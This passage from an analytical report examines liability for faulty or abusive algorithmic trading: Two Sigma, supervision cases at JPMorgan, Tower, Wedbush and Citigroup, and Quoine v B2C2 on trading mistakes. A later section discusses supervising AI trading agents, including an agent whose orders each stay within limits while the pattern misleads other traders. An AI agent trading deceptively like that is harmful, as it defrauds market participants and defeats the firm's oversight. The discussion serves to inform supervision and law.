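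Copying matters because a firm may bet more when several models seem to make the same prediction independently. If one model is secretly a copy of another, the firm counts the same prediction twice. The SEC alleged that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, costing some clients at least $165 million.

In September 2025, US prosecutors charged Wu with securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that he changed the models after Two Sigma had approved them and received about $23 million in pay for one year as a result. When the firm discovered the changes, he allegedly made further changes to hide what he had done. The firm fired him in 2024, and he was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With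 Securities And Wire Fraud*.

These are allegations, and Wu has blamed the firm. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), he called the firm's inadequate controls "illustrative of the dysfunction" caused by a feud between its founders. Poor controls would help explain how one employee could do so much damage, but they would not excuse him if he deceived the firm for money.

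Two Sigma had already agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties for failing to deal with model weaknesses that employees had noticed by March 2019, and for other breaches, according to the SEC (2025). It had also repaid clients $165 million. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and stressed that it had reported the problem itself (InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*). So a firm may have to pay for poor controls even when it says its developer deceived it.

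### Which designers have to register

Since January 2017, US brokerage firms have had to register some of the people who design their trading algorithms. These designers must pass the same kind of qualification exam as securities traders and keep up their training. FINRA had worried that they might not know the trading rules well enough, and wanted to make them accountable for their work.

The registration requirement covers whoever is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm, and whoever supervises that work day to day. If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer turns it into code, both must register. A junior developer on the team generally doesn't have to. The SEC (2016) set out these distinctions when it approved the rule.

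FINRA defined an algorithmic trading strategy as an automated system that generates or routes orders or related messages, such as cancellations. The definition excludes programs that only suggest trades and routers that only pass complete orders to a market. Knight's router also split customers' orders into smaller ones, so the rule would probably have covered its lead developers.

FINRA's registration rule would not have covered Thakkar, because his company was an outside supplier and his customer traded futures, which FINRA does not regulate. Even for shares, outside developers do not have to register. If a brokerage firm commissions an algorithm, the employee who directs the outside developer must register instead. If the firm buys one off the shelf, the employee who monitors it must register. The firm remains responsible for what the algorithm does in either case. The rule would not have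 covered Rosenberg or Wu either, because they worked for investment advisers, not FINRA's member firms.

Registration requires the firm to put named people in charge of the code and gives FINRA more power over them if they break its rules, but it does not make a developer liable for an innocent bug. An exam might have taught Knight's developers more about short selling or order checks, but it would not have revealed the disabled counter.

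### Should developers answer for more?

In these cases, developers got into trouble when regulators or prosecutors believed they had known of a customer's dishonest plan, concealed an error or tampered with a model. Those who made innocent mistakes, even very expensive ones, generally did not. The SEC charged neither Knight's programmers nor the two at AXA Rosenberg, though their employers may have disciplined them privately. Park doesn't fit this pattern, since he seems to have known a good deal. These are also only a few American cases, and other courts might decide differently.

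One argument for wider liability is that a developer may be easier to stop than its customers. Edge hoped to sell Sarao's application to other traders, so it could have equipped many spoofers. Sarao also depended on Edge for repairs. When the software stopped working in December 2014, he complained that he was "getting screwed here without the app". If Edge had refused to fix it, he would at least have had to find another programmer.

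The main argument against holding programmers liable is that they often cannot see how customers use their work. WatersTechnology's *The Jitesh Thakkar Case*, an opinion piece, warned that cases like his would discourage financial software development. Ordinary traders also need programs that resize and cancel orders quickly, and a developer who fears prosecution may refuse legitimate work.

This fear is reasonable because a developer's liability could far exceed its fee. Prosecutors alleged that Sarao's spoofing with Edge's software cost other traders about $10 million, over 400 times Edge's fee. If a careless developer had to cover such losses, few small companies could take the job without expensive insurance.

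Making programmers personally liable for honest bugs could also lead them to hide their mistakes. At AXA Rosenberg, an employee reported the error, but the harm continued because his superior, Rosenberg, suppressed the report. Programmers who expected to be held liable for their own errors would have more reason to do the same. The SEC's decision to spare the executive who argued for disclosure encourages people to report errors.

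Liability should therefore depend on knowledge, but developers should not be able to avoid it by refusing to ask obvious questions. Thakkar could have asked Sarao why he wanted to place orders for 300 contracts and never have them trade. Developers should have a duty to ask when a customer requests a feature with no apparent honest use. This would add very little work, and they would not have to monitor every trade. It would also leave a record of the customer's answer, which was the evidence most lacking at Thakkar's trial.

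## When do firms and managers answer for failing to supervise?

Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties even though it said an employee had deceived it. Regulators can charge a firm in that position with failure to supervise. They can bring the same charge against individual managers, but seldom do in cases about trading programs.

### What the duty requires

In US futures markets, CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires every firm registered with the CFTC to diligently supervise how its partners, employees and legal agents handle its business. A firm breaches the rule if its supervisory system was generally inadequate, or if it had a good system but did not use it diligently, as the CFTC's *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2020) explains. The CFTC does not have to show that any employee broke the law. But if employees committed violations so obvious or frequent that a diligent supervisor should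 have noticed them, those violations count as evidence against the firm.

If an employee breaks the securities laws, the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC sanction a firm or manager who failed reasonably to supervise that employee. Managers have a defence if the firm had sound procedures, they carried out their own duties under those procedures and they had no reason to think anyone else was ignoring them. FINRA's Rule 3110 separately requires brokerage firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system.

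The market access rule, under which the SEC penalised Knight Capital, is narrower. It covers only brokers with access to a securities market, and it lists specific controls on orders.

| Basis of liability | What the regulator must show | Can a careful firm escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employee broke the law in the course of the job | No |
| Failure to supervise, futures | The system was inadequate, or the firm used it carelessly | Yes |
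| Failure to supervise, securities | Someone broke the law and the supervision was unreasonable | Yes |
| Market access rule | The broker lacked reasonably designed controls | Yes |

If a futures trader spoofs the market and the firm's surveillance staff catch and report him the same day, the firm is vicariously liable for the spoofing but has supervised him properly. A firm with no surveillance may breach Regulation 166.3 even if its traders are honest.

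### What JPMorgan missed

In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million, the largest sum the CFTC had ever imposed, for spoofing by its traders in precious metals and US Treasury futures. From 2008 to 2016, traders placed hundreds of thousands of orders that they intended to cancel. The heads of both trading desks took part, according to the CFTC (2020).

Some of this trading was conspicuous. One day in September 2011, a Treasuries trader who wanted to buy 50 contracts placed an order to sell 3,000. He bought his 50 within milliseconds and cancelled the large order less than a third of a second after placing it. Traders also discussed the practice in the bank's electronic chats. In 2009, one of them told a salesman in London that a colleague was "bidding up" the futures in order to sell, and the salesman replied, "that worked!"

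JPMorgan's compliance manual prohibited spoofing, but until 2014 its surveillance system could not identify it effectively. The bank then adopted a better tool but failed to stop the spoofing for two more years. The CFTC listed the warnings the bank had received by then: alerts from its surveillance system, inquiries from CME and the CFTC, and allegations from one of its traders.

The CFTC's short account of the supervisory failure does not give the number of alerts or identify who read them and decided to do nothing. The traders' immediate bosses, the desk heads, were spoofing too and would not have reported them. The failure must therefore have been in compliance or higher management, but the order names no manager in either. According to OCCRP's *U.S. Agencies Impose $920M Fine on JPMorgan*, Daniel Pinto, the bank's co-president, blamed the conduct on individuals who were "no longer with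 the firm".

The bank told the CFTC that it had since hired hundreds of compliance officers. Its software now processes about 100 million messages a month, and analysts review every alert. Supervisors receive a summary of each trader's alerts and must review and affirm their staff's conduct monthly.

### Tower Research and the limits of the duty

A year earlier Tower Research Capital, a New York firm that trades its own money, had paid what was then a record amount for spoofing. Three traders on one team had spoofed share index futures thousands of times between March 2012 and December 2013. They often hid the spoofing with an order splitter, a tool that broke their false orders into smaller ones of random sizes.

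The two settlements are broken down in the same way:

| | JPMorgan, 2020 | Tower, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $436.4 million | $24.4 million |
| Restitution, for other traders' losses | $311.7 million | $32.6 million |
| Disgorgement of gains | $172.0 million | $10.5 million |
| Total | $920.2 million | $67.5 million |

Restitution and disgorgement depended on the harm and the gains, so the penalty is the best measure of how seriously the CFTC took each firm's conduct. JPMorgan's penalty was about 2.5 times its gains, and Tower's was about 2.3 times. The CFTC accused only JPMorgan of failing to supervise, so that charge seems to have added little to the penalty. The comparison is rough, partly because the firms differed in how they cooperated. The CFTC found that some of JPMorgan's initial responses to requests misled investigators.

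The CFTC's *In the Matter of Tower Research Capital LLC* found Tower liable because the law treats its traders' acts as the firm's own. The order does not describe anything Tower's supervisors missed. The CFTC probably brought no supervision charge because Regulation 166.3 applies only to registered firms and, according to the order, Tower gave up its CFTC registrations on 21 March 2012.

Tower's later changes suggest it had found weaknesses. It dismissed the three traders in early 2014, bought better surveillance tools and "changed its senior management", according to the Department of Justice.

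In 2015, the CFTC tried to bring more firms like Tower under direct oversight by proposing Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required many firms that traded their own money by algorithm to register, test their algorithms, limit the size and frequency of orders, and be able to cancel all open orders at once. A revised version in 2016 would have covered only firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average.

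Much of the opposition concerned source code. The CFTC wanted firms to store their programs' code where its staff and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena. Firms considered the code a valuable secret and feared leaks. The 2016 version required the commissioners to approve access, but critics were still not satisfied.

The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and instead adopted broad principles that require exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading and to apply risk controls to every electronic order. This was a reasonable way to stop oversized orders. But an exchange cannot easily see whether a trading firm's managers read their surveillance alerts, and unregistered firms are not subject to any equivalent of Regulation 166.3.

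### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a customer's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of share index units instead of the box for their value, and the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing index price with minus one. The total therefore appeared as minus 58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected for a sale.

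A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were "soft" ones, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A second pop-up showed the correct value of what remained, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the basket from there:

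| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion |
| Sent to the execution system | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival there | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The trading algorithm was designed to sell a very large basket gradually over the day, and it worked as intended. Its slow pace is one reason the damage was not far worse.

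Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but London had none. In March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices jump, staff loosened another control so that it suspended an order only after the share's price had moved by 15 per cent instead of 5. Nobody reviewed that setting until after the accident.

The monitoring teams did not help either. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. The usual monitoring team was on leave. The replacement team was calling other desks to find out why the market had fallen, and did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team, whose software had filtered out most of its alerts, e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the cancellation.

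The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined it £33.9 million. Both fines included a 30 per cent discount for settling. In 2025 the Swiss exchange's regulator fined it another 500,000 francs, according to the Insurance Journal (2025).

The PRA penalised failings over a longer period than the FCA did, going back to April 2018. In May that year, the firm sent an exchange a large purchase order without the matching sale and lost $2.7 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) found the firm's failings "all the more egregious" because the PRA and the firm's own risk and compliance staff had repeatedly pointed out weak controls. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately and never following a trade through all of them. An end-to-end test might have revealed what happened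 to the total when the data feed failed.

Neither notice names or penalises the trader. Citigroup placed the trader on leave while it reviewed the incident, according to American Banker's *Citigroup’s fat-finger trade seen costing bank more than $50 million*. Fortune (2024) reported two years later that the trader's identity was still not public. After the Swiss fine, a spokesperson for the bank called the event "an individual error". The regulators' view is more convincing. The trader was careless to ignore a screen showing $196 billion, but a firm that handles thousands of orders has to expect someone to click through a warning eventually.

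### The Wedbush managers

The UK notices do not name any of Citigroup's managers either. The clearest American case against individual managers over automated market access involved Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker that let about 50 trading firms send orders to exchanges under its name. Some firms had thousands of traders, many of them overseas and unknown to Wedbush. Together the firms traded about 10 billion shares a month.

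About 80 per cent of the firms used trading platforms that Wedbush did not control. Those firms could change or switch off the settings that were meant to block illegal trades, and sometimes did so without telling Wedbush. The market access rule required Wedbush to control those settings itself.

The SEC charged Wedbush and two of its managers in June 2014, and all three settled in November. Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million. Jeffrey Bell, an executive vice president, and Christina Fillhart, a senior vice president, paid just over $85,000 between them without admitting the findings, according to a press release from the SEC (2014).

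The SEC did not charge Bell with failure to supervise. It found that he had "caused" the firm's breach, which means that he contributed to it and knew or should have known that he would. This is a standard of negligence, but the evidence in the SEC (2014) order goes further:

- Bell and Fillhart had authority to change the firm's market access controls without approval from its president.
- In 2009, Bell had written to the SEC that giving market access to customers who were not brokers required "the highest level of due diligence, oversight and controls".
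- In May 2011, SEC staff sent Bell a letter about deficient controls, and in July they told both managers in person that they were worried about the firm's largest such customer.
- Late that year the managers discussed the risks this customer posed and decided to keep it. They ended the relationship in October 2012.
- Their bonuses depended partly on their division's profits, and so on how much these customers traded.

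Bell paid about $51,500, about a sixth of the $310,000 in bonuses he received during the period, and he kept his salary. A penalty of that size would hardly make a manager turn away a profitable customer, though the damage to the manager's reputation might.

Wedbush's president signed the inaccurate annual certificate but was not charged. He had relied on an internal review that two employees were asked to do on a Friday. Their report, dated the following Monday, did not mention the market access rule, and they did not test any of the controls the rule required.

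Regulators rarely bring cases against managers for failing to supervise. In 2012 the SEC settled such a case with three executives of Hold Brothers, a broker whose overseas traders had placed false orders. The regulators' orders against Knight, JPMorgan, Tower and Citigroup sanctioned no managers for poor supervision. Other senior figures were punished for their own conduct. Michael Nowak, who ran JPMorgan's precious metals desk, was convicted of spoofing, and Barr Rosenberg lost his career for hiding an error.

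The Wedbush case suggests why there are so few such cases. Bell had the authority to fix the problem, had been personally warned about it and had a financial reason to ignore it, and the SEC could document all three. In a large bank, authority is often divided among committees and departments, and a warning may reach dozens of people. Regulators also find it easier to settle with a firm, which has more money and less to lose than a person whose career is at stake.

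### Naming someone before anything goes wrong

After the 2008 financial crisis, UK regulators struggled to hold bank executives responsible. The UK tried to solve this problem of divided authority with the senior managers regime, which began in 2016. Under the regime, banks and the largest investment firms must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can sanction the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

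Regulators still have to prove that the manager fell short. The original legislation required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament removed that requirement in May 2016, two months after the regime began. The regime has also required firms to check each year that certain less senior staff, including those who approve trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs.

The regime had been running for six years when the Citigroup trader entered the basket. Some senior manager must have been responsible for the London equities business, but the regulators penalised only the firm in their two notices. They may have concluded that the managers had acted reasonably, or they may not have looked into it.

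In 2018, another bank, TSB, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the company supplying the system was ready. Like Bell, he had relied too heavily on assurances from others. The case did not involve trading, but it shows that a manager can be personally liable for trusting a supplier's software.

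The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018 under a law called MiFID II, focus on what a firm must do. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and after any material change, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must monitor trading as it happens and have a kill switch that can cancel all its open orders at once. Every year it must review its algorithms and controls, and senior management must approve the resulting report. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

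Rules need to both list the required controls and make named managers responsible for them. Citigroup's managers would have known from such a list that the London system was deficient, but not which of them had to fix it. Without the list, a named manager could argue afterwards that nobody had said what was expected. US law has parts of both approaches, such as the chief executive's certificate under the market access rule, but no general system that assigns each part of a firm's business to a named manager.

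### When the firm's own staff use AI

Firms now give AI agents some of the work that employees and older programs used to do. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its December 2025 annual oversight report, reminds brokerage firms that FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Those rules include Rule 3110, so a firm that uses AI as part of its supervision may need to consider whether the model is accurate and reliable.

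FINRA suggests that firms record their prompts to a model, its outputs, and which version they used and when. It also suggests that they consider which data and systems an agent may reach, where a person should have to approve its actions, and how to track and restrict what it does. Most of these suggestions would have been familiar to Knight's engineers, but recording versions matters more with AI because the same request may produce a different result after an update.

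Ruppert, the FINRA executive, added in January 2026 that agents may lack "the transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". He said the types of agent that firms were beginning to explore included trade execution agents, which analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out trades. He also said his remarks created no new legal requirements.

FINRA phrases all of its guidance as suggestions that firms "may want to consider." A firm does not break a rule by ignoring one, but if its agent later causes losses, the firm will find it hard to argue that it could not have known about the risk.

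The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, issued more detailed guidance in February 2026, which is also not binding. The guidance resulted partly from a review that followed the "2022 flash crash in the Nordics", which Citigroup's mistaken order caused.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) makes several points that matter for AI:

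- Trading still counts as algorithmic if a person approves each order, as long as a program chose the price, size or timing. A program that only suggests an investment to a trader is exempt if the trader then executes it without an algorithm.
- Retraining a machine learning component is among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again. Small adjustments can also add up to a material change.
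- A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. It must understand the algorithm well enough to control it, and be able to shut it down without the supplier's consent.

Firms should also consider the influence of AI in their annual reviews, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

ESMA's guidance on suppliers is hard to follow for a bank that builds a trading agent on an outside developer's language model. The bank cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer may update it. The bank would need a contract that requires the developer either to announce updates in advance or to let the bank keep the old version while it tests the new one. The bank would bear the regulatory responsibility even if the developer had made the mistake, although it might be able to sue the developer for its losses.

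American rules on supervision are also hard to apply to AI agents. Regulation 166.3 requires a firm to supervise its employees and agents, but "agents" there means legal agents, not software. The SEC can charge a firm with failure to supervise only if another person broke the law, and an AI agent is not a person. If an AI agent places an illegal order and no employee did anything wrong, the SEC may be unable to bring that charge. Regulators could still examine how the firm supervised the staff who set up the agent, and a broker would still have to meet Rule 3110 and the market access rule.

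### Can people supervise what they cannot follow?

If nobody can explain why an agent placed an order, supervision may turn into paperwork. A manager might sign a form stating that the agent is under control, and a committee might review a report that nobody fully understands, leaving the firm with records to show the regulator.

Certifications and written policies have already proved unreliable at firms using much simpler systems than AI agents. Wedbush's president certified the firm's controls based on a review that had not tested them. Knight's chief executive believed he was certifying that the firm complied, but it did not. JPMorgan had a written ban on spoofing while the heads of two desks were spoofing.

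Requiring a person to approve each action would not necessarily help. Reading Citigroup's 711 warnings at five seconds each would have taken about an hour, and the trader was trying to complete a hedge while prices moved. A supervisor asked to approve an agent's actions hundreds of times a day would soon click "OK" out of habit. The supervisor would also tend to see only what the agent selected for display, and a single wrong number on a screen misled Citigroup's trader.

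But people can control much of what a system does without following its reasoning. A hard limit on the value of a basket would have stopped Citigroup's order whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent had entered it. Limits on losses, on the number of orders per second and on which markets an agent may use also work regardless of who or what places the order. A regulator can check such limits by submitting a test order that exceeds them, and the result is much harder to fake than a signed form.

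Limits work less well against deception, because each of an agent's orders may be within every limit while the pattern misleads other traders. Supervisors would then have to look for the signs that prosecutors look for in spoofing cases, such as large orders that almost never trade. They would need to monitor what the agent does, but would not need an explanation of its reasoning. JPMorgan's experience shows that alerts are useless unless somebody has the time and authority to act on them.

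Firms will probably use AI for some of this surveillance, and Ruppert reported that some were already exploring it. This may be the only way to keep up with agents that trade quickly. But a supervisor who cannot follow the trading agent may then have to rely on another system that is just as hard to follow. Firms should at least test the surveillance by planting examples of forbidden trading and counting how many it catches.

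The law should not let a firm use its own ignorance as a defence. Under a standard of reasonable supervision, a firm might argue that no supervisor could have foreseen what its agent did. If regulators accepted this, a firm would be safer from penalties with an agent it could not understand than with a simple program. ESMA avoids this by expecting a firm to understand and control any algorithm it uses, including one it bought. A firm that cannot do this for a particular task should give the agent less authority, for example by letting it propose trades within a fixed budget but not raise the budget or change the limits.

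## Who bears the loss from a faulty automated trade?

A fine rarely helps whoever lost money on a bad trade. Knight Capital's penalty, for example, went to the US Treasury. Traders who want their money back have to get the trade cancelled or find someone to sue.

### When does a trade stand?

By default, a trade binds the parties whose programs made it, even if they did not know about it at the time. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on English cases to explain why. In one, policies issued automatically by shared software bound the insurers who used it, even though they did not know about each policy, because they had chosen to make contracts that way. If a firm could withdraw from any trade its program made by mistake, nobody could rely on a trade until the other side had checked it.

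An exchange's rules can change this default by letting it cancel some trades. For example, if an exchange can cancel trades more than 30 per cent away from the last price, and a share last traded at $10, it could cancel a sale at $6 but not one at $8. Knight bore most of its loss because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled few of Knight's trades.

An exchange may also limit what it has to pay when its own systems fail. Members of the Tokyo Stock Exchange agreed that the exchange would owe them damages only if it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, disclaimed all responsibility for its users' losses. But neither exchange's terms fully protected it in court.

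### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine was the main market maker on its own exchange. One of its programs, the Quoter, collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter, so the program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no error message because that alert was switched off.

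Over the next six days the old orders ran out, leaving the order book almost empty. Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. Quoine's system monitored such loans by calculating the cost of buying the ether back from the orders in the book. With so few orders left, the system flagged both customers as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

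That price came from B2C2, an English market maker whose director, Maxime Boonen, had designed its trading program almost single-handedly. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange, so it would have stopped in an empty market. To prevent this, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. He had earlier set the fallback at 50.

On 19 April B2C2's program sold about 309 ether in thirteen trades:

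| | Price of one ether | Cost of 309.25 ether |
|---|---|---|
| Market rate | about 0.04 bitcoin | about 12.4 bitcoin |
| Disputed trades | 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin | about 3,092.5 bitcoin |

The buyers did not have nearly that much. Pulsar owned about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's system did not check this before trading for it.

Early the next morning, Boonen e-mailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades the same day, with Pulsar's strong encouragement, and B2C2 sued Quoine for breach of contract.

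Quoine's terms said that a completed order was "irreversible". But Quoine relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades. The statement allowed it to cancel a transaction at an "aberrant value". All five appeal judges held that the statement was not part of the contract, because posting it did not notify users that their terms had changed. The majority added that it would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered prices that the exchange's system had got wrong, and 10 bitcoin was the price B2C2's program was supposed to quote.

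### What counts as a mistake?

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release someone from a contract when only one side was mistaken. Singapore law has two versions of it:

- At common law, the mistake must concern a term of the contract, such as the price, and the other party must actually have known about it. The contract is then void, which means it never existed.
- In equity, a more flexible body of law, it is enough that the other party ought to have known about the mistake, but that party must also have acted unconscionably. A court can then set the contract aside.

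If a seller means to quote a price per piece but writes "per pound", and a buyer who knows the trade notices the slip and accepts at once, the seller can escape the contract. A mistake about background facts is not enough. In an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The sale would have stood even if the seller had known what the trainer believed, unless the seller also knew that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats.

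The majority thought Pulsar and Tomita had made a mistake about the background to the trades by assuming that Quoine's exchange would work properly. The programs on both sides had traded at the prices their rules produced. These findings were enough to defeat the common law defence, but the majority also considered what B2C2 had known, and that part of the ruling matters most for other automated trades.

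### Why the programmer's knowledge mattered

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they happened. If courts considered only what people knew at the moment of a trade, a firm that traded by program could never lose under this doctrine, however obvious the other side's mistake. The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had pointed out that this result could not be right.

The majority looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input. A court could therefore trace a strange price back to the rule that produced it and ask why the programmer had written that rule. The American judges in Michael Coscia's spoofing case had similarly inferred his intent from his program's cancellation rules.

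The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Low and Mik objected that no programmer can know about a future mistake. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details.

The programmer's knowledge is relevant from the writing of the program until the trade. If Boonen had chosen the fallback price innocently, but then noticed on the evening of 19 April that a fault had emptied Quoine's order book and left his program running to profit from it, his knowledge would have counted against B2C2. The majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program, so a firm could not avoid the rule by hiring an outside developer and keeping the developer ignorant.

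Boonen knew that the order book might empty, possibly through his own or someone else's error, and that his program would then offer ether at 10 bitcoin. But the trial judge accepted that he thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. He set the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. There was no evidence that he had thought about customers with loans. He changed his code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's oversight, but the judge accepted that this was a coincidence.

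The majority concluded that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". They called his choice of price opportunistic but not sinister. His e-mail did not change their minds, because he sent it after the trades, and a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way.

A weakness of this test is that it can favour a programmer who thinks less carefully. If Boonen had worked out who might pay 250 times the market price, he would have been more likely to lose. The law limits this advantage by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge, but Boonen's lack of curiosity seems to have been genuine.

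B2C2 won on breach of contract, but the appeal court did not decide how much Quoine owed because the trial had dealt only with liability. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that handing it over would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that its terms did not give it that power and that the common law version of mistake did not apply, so he relied on equity.

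Courts normally judge a mistake in its circumstances, he argued. A trader who hears an absurd price on a day when nothing unusual has happened in the market knows the other side has made a mistake. The majority left out those circumstances and asked what Boonen had thought when he wrote the program, many months earlier. On that approach, Quoine could succeed only by showing that Boonen had foreseen this particular breakdown, which was impossible, or had believed that any sale at his fallback price must be a mistake.

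Mance did not accept that traders agree to such results merely by using programs. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known the circumstances of the trade. To him, such a trader would obviously have concluded that something had gone wrong at Quoine. B2C2 was connected to fifteen exchanges and could see that nothing extraordinary had happened elsewhere, and Boonen's e-mail, which the trial judge had not mentioned in his judgment, blamed a breakdown at Quoine.

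Mance thought that conduct after a trade could also be unconscionable. In his view, B2C2 had done nothing wrong in getting the bitcoin, but it was wrong to insist on keeping it once it knew of the mistake. He cited an earlier case in which he had ruled against a man who bought a car and kept a valuable registration plate that the seller had left on it by mistake.

Mance thought Quoine's carelessness should not rule out relief, since people who make mistakes have often been careless. The same breakdown could have happened without fault, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. Quoine could have written better terms, but the law of mistake protects many people who could have done the same.

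He also thought a court applying equity could protect outsiders by refusing to cancel a trade if someone else had since bought the goods in good faith. This is difficult in fast markets. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that those sales prevented the cancellation, but in another case a firm might lose the first trade and still have to honour the ones that followed from it.

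The majority's best argument was that everyone on the exchange had agreed to trade without seeing the terms in advance or bargaining for a right to review them. If a court adds that right later, traders may dispute less extreme prices too. Reasonable traders would all recognise a price of 250 times the market rate as an error, but they might well disagree about one and a half times the market rate.

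Mance reached the fairer result on these facts, because B2C2 had no good claim to a windfall that it immediately recognised as the result of a breakdown. The majority's rule is more predictable, and it puts the loss on the exchange, which was in the best position to prevent the problem. Quoine could have made the outcome both fair and predictable by telling users clearly that it would cancel any trade at, say, more than twice the market price.

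### Programs whose answers nobody wrote

The majority confined its rule to deterministic programs, and added that such a program cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions. Older trading software usually has both repeatable output and fixed responses, but a program can have the first without the second. A machine learning model with fixed settings may always give the same answer to the same question, though no programmer chose that answer. A court can trace a price to a programmer's reasons only if a programmer wrote the rule behind it. The majority's reasoning would therefore not fit most AI agents, even if their operators made them repeatable.

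The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own". *AI-powered investments* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, noted that a court might reach a different result for a system that operates independently of its programmers.

Suppose an operator tells an AI agent to keep offering ether for sale, and the agent decides by itself to ask for 10 bitcoin when the market empties. A court could handle the resulting trade in several ways:

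- It could ask what the operator knew. The trial judge thought that for a simple machine, such as a kitchen blender, the relevant knowledge belongs to the person using it. An operator who saw the agent's strange prices and let it continue would lose the windfall, but one who never looked would probably keep it.
- It could apply Mance's test and ask how a reasonable trader would have understood the trade. The court would not need to know how the agent arrived at the price or whether anyone had foreseen it.
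- It could examine how the firm designed the system. An English court recently considered automated systems that fraudsters deceive, in a case brought by Denmark's tax authority. According to Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, a firm can sue for such a fraud, but it has to use the system's design to show that it relied on the false information. A firm that cannot explain its AI would struggle to do that.

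In 2020, the majority of the Singapore court did not think the law needed a more fundamental redesign, but thought legislation might be appropriate if it did. A UK legal statement on AI harms also concluded that existing common law should be enough, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

Mance's test is the most promising for AI agents. It would give operators no reason to avoid watching their agents, and it would treat a trade the same whether a person, a script or a language model had set the price. Its main drawback is uncertainty about how it would apply to less extreme prices, which exchanges could reduce by publishing price limits.

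### The exchange that waited too long

A Singapore court held Quoine liable for cancelling trades it had no right to cancel. The Tokyo Stock Exchange had the power to stop trading but was slow to use it.

On 8 December 2005 an employee of Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, meant to sell one share of J-Com for 610,000 yen but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for one yen each. J-Com had only 14,500 shares. A warning appeared that the price was beyond the limit, but the employee overrode it by pressing Enter twice.

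Mizuho tried to cancel within about a minute and a half. A bug in the exchange's system blocked the cancellation and returned a message that the order was already complete. The law professor Mihoko Sumida, in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*, translated the main parts of the Tokyo High Court's 2013 judgment, which reconstructs what happened:

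| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | The mistaken order reaches the market |
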